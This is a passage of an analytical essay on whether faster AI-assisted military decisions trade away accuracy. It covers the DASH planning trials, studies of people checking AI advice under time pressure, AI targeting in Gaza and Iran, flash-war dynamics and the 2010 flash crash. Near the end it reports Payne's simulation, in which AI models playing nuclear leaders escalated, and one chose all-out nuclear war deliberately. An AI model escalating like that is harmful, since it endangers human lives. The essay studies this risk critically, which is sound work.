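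Both accounts can be true if the staff's plans were faulty about as often as the AI's, but neither gives the staff's error rate. At equal accuracy, generating many more plans also means generating more faulty ones. Two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% were valid, each company would have produced about 1,800 invalid ones. A commander needs only one good plan per problem, so the number of faulty plans matters less than whether someone can identify the good ones.

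In DASH-3, that autumn, American, British and Canadian staff worked on more complex problems. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the staff took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. Because that tool was both faster and more accurate, it was probably on a higher tradeoff curve than the staff, not just at a less cautious point on the same curve. With only a minute to plan, the staff would presumably have produced an even smaller share of viable plans.

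The experiment gives only one point on the speed–accuracy curve for humans and one for machines, and its conditions favoured the machines. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, described the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately stressed the staff and gave them problems outside their training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people often forgot under pressure.

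The company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the data and rewritten the guidance so its software could use them. The figure of under a minute leaves out the time this took. In a real operation, new information would keep arriving, and someone would have to prepare it before the tool could plan with it.

The 97% is also the score of the winning tool, and the best of several competitors usually does less well in its next trial. Henley gives no figures for the other tools. The organisers added weather by hand because their simulation could not fully include it, although weather had caused trouble in DASH-2. They scored plans for set problems, so the results don't show how a tool would cope with an enemy who had studied it and was trying to mislead it. Generating plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for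 operational use. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a similar Army project whose findings were still preliminary in November 2026.

The trials therefore support the second premise for planning from clean data, and leave it open for the rest of command.

### Can people check what machines propose?

The third premise is true, since reviewing a plan takes longer than not reviewing it, but the value of a review depends on how many errors it catches and how much time it needs. Suppose a planner can check an AI plan properly in two minutes. Checking all ten plans from DASH-2 would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three of their own. Checking only the most promising one would still save most of that time. If the planner has only 20 seconds for each plan, the process stays fast, but the check may be little better than a guess.

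In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested how well future officers handle such advice. They gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. The cadets then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

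Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested, which gives some support to the idea that training helps.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust of the AI. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, which is almost exactly the total number of easy trials in which cadets received AI advice. It therefore seems to include participants who had answered correctly from the start and had no reason to switch.

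Everyone in that experiment was in a hurry, so it cannot show what hurrying does. Other researchers have varied the time available:

- Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, describe a luggage-screening study by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey. People performed worse with 4.5 seconds per X-ray than with nine, whether or not they had automated advice, and they accepted many wrong recommendations.
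- They also describe an experiment by Monica Tatasciore and Shayne Loft, in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer wrong recommendations with 12 seconds than with 25.
- In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a pathology experiment with 28 participants, the weight people gave to AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports.
- *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that hurried people relied too much on the AI when they saw its advice before making their own decision.

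Salatino and colleagues' own experiment was closer to combat. They gave 36 Belgian cadets and officers either four or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch drone attacks, with or without AI advice. Participants felt less responsible when they had advice and when they had less time. The researchers had expected time pressure to change people's decisions by making them depend more on the AI, but they report no effect of time or advice on how often people attacked. Overall, time pressure makes human checks less effective but still useful, and how much less effective depends on the task.

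### Who sets the pace?

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish two sources of time pressure. Some of it comes from the situation itself. For example, a nuclear missile usually reaches its target in less than 30 minutes, and the defender can't lengthen the flight. Commanders create the rest when they expect people to keep up with machines.

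Amoroso and colleagues cite Israel's use of AI to propose targets in Gaza as an example of created pressure. According to anonymous sources in *+972 Magazine*, automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each. These reports are disputed. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds is probably false. They attribute the results to the confidence level commanders chose to accept.

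If the original reports are accurate, one reviewer would have needed 33 minutes to approve a day's targets. At ten minutes per target, the same list would have taken nearly 17 hours, which a few more reviewers could have handled. A military can therefore relieve time pressure it has created itself by adding staff or striking fewer targets. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that armed forces are instead increasingly treating human judgment as "the bottleneck to remove".

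### AI targeting in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest test of fast AI-assisted targeting so far. The US military has confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, with help from the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Nobody has published how much of the pace was due to AI and how much to the number of aircraft and missiles available.

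On the first day, a US strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). AI's role is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) mentions only AI in its headline, but it summarises Bloomberg's account of a Pentagon review that lists overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. In October the review was still unpublished, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision.

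If the images were out of date, studying them longer would not have saved the school. Reviewers would have needed both a reason and enough time to obtain new images or consult other sources.

There is also no public error rate for these strikes or for a comparable slower campaign. Even at a constant error rate, a faster campaign does more harm, since a 1% rate means 130 mistakes across 13,000 targets and 13 across 1,300. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven was introduced, but that alone doesn't show that the software was responsible.

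As for the first premise, nearly nine months of war had brought no conclusive victory. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A slower campaign might have gone no better, but striking targets quickly had not been enough to win.

### Buying time, or requiring it

Supporters of military AI reply that speed can help people deliberate. If machines collect and analyse information faster, commanders have longer to think before they must act. After a nuclear warning, a few extra minutes could be extremely valuable.

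Amoroso and colleagues call this an illusion. Because even a rare false alarm could start a nuclear war, leaders would have to verify what the AI reported, and verifying the output of an opaque system might use up the time saved. However, Amoroso and colleagues give no measurements, and leaders must verify warnings from existing systems too, so only the additional checking reduces the time saved. If AI detects a launch four minutes sooner and adds three minutes of checking, leaders still gain one minute. A system that directs them to the radar data would be easier to verify than one that gives only a score.

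In conventional war, commanders can use the time that AI saves to think or to attack more targets. Feldstein says that current targeting systems serve mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, which suggests that attacking more targets is the more common use.

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, written for the US policy group ARI, Jacqueline Viteznik argues that the law should require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. She relies partly on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars, who understand very little of the situation in under three seconds and understand more with up to about seven. The rule would exempt defences against incoming projectiles, and commanders could waive it when necessary.

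Viteznik accepts that an enemy without such a rule could act faster. This is a serious disadvantage in fights that last seconds, although her exemptions cover many of them. It matters little when the target is a building, because five seconds make no practical difference to a strike that took hours to plan. A delay that short also adds almost no protection. It is close to the shorter time limits in the drone and luggage experiments, so it may be enough to notice an obvious mistake but not to investigate a doubtful one. For planned strikes, a useful rule would have to set a much longer minimum or require reviewers to consult a second source.

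### How closely does command resemble a laboratory task?

A soldier deciding whether to fire faces a choice quite like the moving-dots task. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* applies the drift–diffusion model to this choice. Faster decisions under pressure are not always less accurate. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel under threat of electric shock responded sooner and with less confidence, but told friend from foe about as well as without the threat.

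Military command is further from laboratory conditions, where the dots on a screen are not designed to deceive anyone. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) lists a thinking adversary among the features that set military work with robots apart. The proof that the drift–diffusion model is optimal assumes independent samples of evidence, but an enemy who plants a decoy may fool several sensors at once, so ten reports that agree may provide no more evidence than one.

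Commanders also have to come up with their options, whereas a participant in a laboratory trial knows both possible answers before it begins. Much of the 19 minutes in DASH-3 presumably went into thinking of plans. Military decisions do not always have a correct answer against which to measure accuracy. The assessors in DASH-3 could judge whether a plan was viable, but a viable plan may still be poor.

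In a laboratory experiment, the stimulus stays the same while the participant thinks, but a commander who waits ten minutes may receive a new satellite image, lose the target or come under attack. The value of waiting can change from one minute to the next, and it depends partly on how long the opponent is prepared to wait.

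## Flash war and the interaction of fast opposing systems

In a flash war, automated systems on two sides react to each other and start or escalate a conflict before people can intervene. Hyperwar, by contrast, describes how quickly each side can decide. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the think tank CNAS, used the term "flash war" in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He warned there, and again in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), that hacking or unexpected interactions between autonomous weapons could make a conflict spiral out of human control. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) makes a similar argument without the term. It imagines swarms of armed drones deployed close together during a crisis, with control software that has a split second to respond to signs of attack. A glint of sunlight that looked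 like a rocket flame could then start a battle that neither government wanted.

Such a spiral can arise from the interaction of systems that are each working as intended. Altmann and Sauer give the example of a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in 2011. One seller's software set its price at 0.998 times the other's, while the other seller's software charged 1.27 times the first seller's price, so every round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. This went on for weeks because nobody was checking. Faster updates would have left less time to notice the spiral.

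Militaries would struggle to find such interactions in advance because they keep their software secret from each other. A flash war also doesn't require fully autonomous weapons, because people who approve whatever a fast system recommends can contribute to the same escalation. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three US officers, wrote a fictional history of a "flash war" in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

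### Two rivals and a false alarm

Fear of acting second can endanger both sides, as an invented example illustrates. Two rivals each try to judge whether the other is attacking, when neither is. Each rival's judgment follows the drift–diffusion model, with the drift rate and noise set to 1 as before, and each strikes if its evidence wrongly reaches the threshold for "attack". The percentages in this example do not estimate any real risk.

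| Situation | Drift rate | Threshold | Average decision time | Each side strikes by mistake | At least one side strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 1 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| One hurries | 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.76 and 1.93 | 11.9% and 1.8% | 13.5% |
| Both hurry | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 11.9% | 22.4% |
| Both hurry, and their alerts look like attacks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 26.9% | 46.6% |
| Both hurry, with better sensors | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 1.8% | 3.6% |
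| Both can afford to wait | 1 | 3 | 2.99 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

If one side lowers its threshold from 2 to 1, it usually decides first, which gives the other side a reason to do the same. Once both have lowered their thresholds, neither has an advantage, but the chance that at least one strikes by mistake has risen from 3.6% to 22.4%. This risk accumulates over repeated alarms. Scharre cites a Chatham House count of 13 near-misses with nuclear weapons between 1962 and 2002. Over 13 alarms, the chance of at least one mistaken strike would be 38% if both sides kept a threshold of 2 and 96% if both lowered it to 1.

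The calculation assumes that both sides need as much evidence to stand down as to strike, and that their errors are independent. If a solar storm misled both in exactly the same way, the chance of at least one strike would be 11.9% instead of 22.4%, but whenever one side struck, the other would too.

Independence also fails when each side treats the other's reaction as evidence. A country that fears an attack may launch aircraft and move its missiles, which looks like preparation for an attack. Suppose these alerts halve both drift rates because they make the true signs of peace harder to read. The chance of a mistaken strike then rises to 46.6%. This row is the closest to a flash war because the two sides' responses to each other create part of the danger.

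If better sensors double both drift rates, the hurried pair becomes as safe as the careful pair was, and decides in a quarter of the time. This benefit lasts only if neither side lowers its threshold again to decide even faster. If both lower theirs to 0.5, the risk returns to 22.4%.

Leaders can also make waiting less dangerous. A country whose nuclear submarines would survive a first strike can still retaliate, so it has less reason to act on weak evidence. If this lets both sides raise their thresholds to 3, the risk falls to 0.5%. In 1985 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, defined destabilising weapons in similar terms. Altmann and Sauer quote its concern about incentives to "attack quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information". Altmann and Sauer also worry that autonomous underwater vehicles could track nuclear submarines. An advance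 in sensing could therefore both improve a country's warning of attack and make its rival's retaliatory forces less secure.

Waiting is most useful when it brings in a different kind of evidence. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported the alarm as a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. More reports from them might only have strengthened the false alarm, whereas Petrov drew on what he knew about nuclear strategy. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. An automated response would have taken the number of missiles into account only if its designers had anticipated the need.

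### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The usual analogy for flash war is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points that day, much of it within minutes, before recovering to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a report on the crash that autumn.

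The report blamed the crash on a large investor's program, which sold E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and then began selling them, often to one another. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

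The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in it for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how buying then increased and the price began to recover. The investor's program, which had driven the fall, kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, so the pause worked without switching it off. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reproduces the official explanation that a pause gives traders time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset.

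However, the pause applied to only one contract. At about 2:45 a second crisis began in individual shares, some of which traded for a cent. Regulators later added automatic trading halts, called circuit breakers, for individual shares. If the analogy holds, a pause between two navies would not stop escalation between their countries' cyber forces.

The cause of the crash is also less certain than the official report suggests. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a senior CFTC official said he was partly responsible for the conditions that led to the crash. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the fall worse. The crash is good evidence that fast systems can amplify a shock, but weaker evidence that they can cause a disaster by themselves.

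Exchanges limited the damage in 2010 through their power to stop every trader at once and by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. War also lacks these safeguards, because no outside authority can halt both armies and nobody can reverse a missile strike.

War is safer than the stock market in one respect, because trades take effect almost immediately, while ships, aircraft and long-range missiles need minutes or hours to arrive. A flash war is therefore more plausible in cyberspace or between drones at close range than in an exchange of long-range missiles. But a fast clash could lead to a slower and larger one, for example if a cyberattack accidentally spread into a nuclear command network and was mistaken for preparation for a first strike.

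Scharre suggests that a human operator can act as a circuit breaker by approving each attack separately. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. In the first case, the operator approved the shot because the system had misidentified a British jet as a missile. Human approval did not prevent the mistake, but people could stop the system before it repeated the mistake many times. That protection is harder to keep when an enemy is shooting back, because a side that pauses when its enemy does not may lose its weapons.

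### What wargames and simulations add

No known war has begun as a flash war, so researchers have used wargames to study the risk. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from the US research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. A single wargame can show that such escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is.

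The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2019 that speed and reduced human control affect deterrence differently. Speed can make leaders fear defeat before they have time to respond, which tempts them to strike first. Reduced control can make a threat more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites later experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which found that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A government might therefore give up control on purpose to frighten a rival, which would also remove the person who could have stopped a mistake.

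Payne also ran his own simulation, in which three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. On each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender, which Payne scored at −95, to all-out nuclear war, which he scored at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

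Twelve of the games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) in the games without deadlines and 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning) in the games with them. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one.

The deadlines in Payne's game limited the number of turns, not the time or text the models had for thinking on each turn, so the result does not show how haste affects accuracy. The actions also had no correct answer, so Payne could not measure whether the models made more errors. Finally, the deadlines changed the best strategy, because the side with more territory at the end won. A model that was behind therefore had little to lose by gambling in the last turns.

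The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them. In one, the prompt for both models stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, defeat meant the end of the regime, and "all options must be considered". The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. Deadlines also did not make every model more aggressive, since Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without them.

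GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. Payne's rules gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical nuclear strikes in the other, both extreme choices, and the rule turned each into all-out war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

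The comparison most relevant to flash war is between pairs of models. In the same alliance scenario, with no deadline, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, an escalation level of 125. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575, and Claude and Gemini reached 850. One game per pair is very little evidence, and newer models have since replaced all three. Still, the results suggest that testing a model against one opponent may reveal little about how it will behave against another.

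### Agreeing to pause

A minimum review time binds only the side that adopts it, so rivals would have to agree on pauses. They might program nearby drones to hold fire for a set period after an unexplained shot while officers on both sides contacted each other. Such a rule would help most if each side expected the other to follow it. Otherwise, an attacker could fire first and complete its attack while the other side held fire.

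Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Scharre doubts it would have helped Petrov, because American officials would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one. A hotline is more useful if it carries information the other side can check, such as the location of a missing drone or advance notice of a rocket test.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control over nuclear weapons, and a declaration on responsible military AI endorsed by 60 countries. It also proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement that set rules for American and Soviet ships meeting at sea. Altmann and Sauer doubt that states would accept limits on how their swarms interact, because the limits would take away too much military capability.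 They prefer a treaty banning autonomous weapons altogether.

Either approach would be difficult to verify, because an autonomous drone can look identical to a remotely controlled one and a state could change the software within minutes of an inspection. Altmann and Sauer therefore favour a "glass box" in each weapon. The state would keep a record of the sensor data and human commands preceding each attack, and the box would store a time-stamped code calculated from that record. If the state altered the record before giving it to investigators, the record would produce a different code. The method could help establish after a clash whether a person had ordered the attack or whether a weapon had complied with an agreed pause. It could not stop a violation as it happened, and it would not cover any weapon that a state had secretly left without a box.

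Rival militaries can verify the distance between their forces more easily than they can verify each other's software. If two sides keep their drones 50 kilometres apart, a drone flying at 200 kilometres per hour takes 15 minutes to cross the gap, and satellites or radar can confirm that both sides are complying. A missile travelling at one kilometre per second would cross the same gap in 50 seconds, and the distance would not slow a cyberattack.
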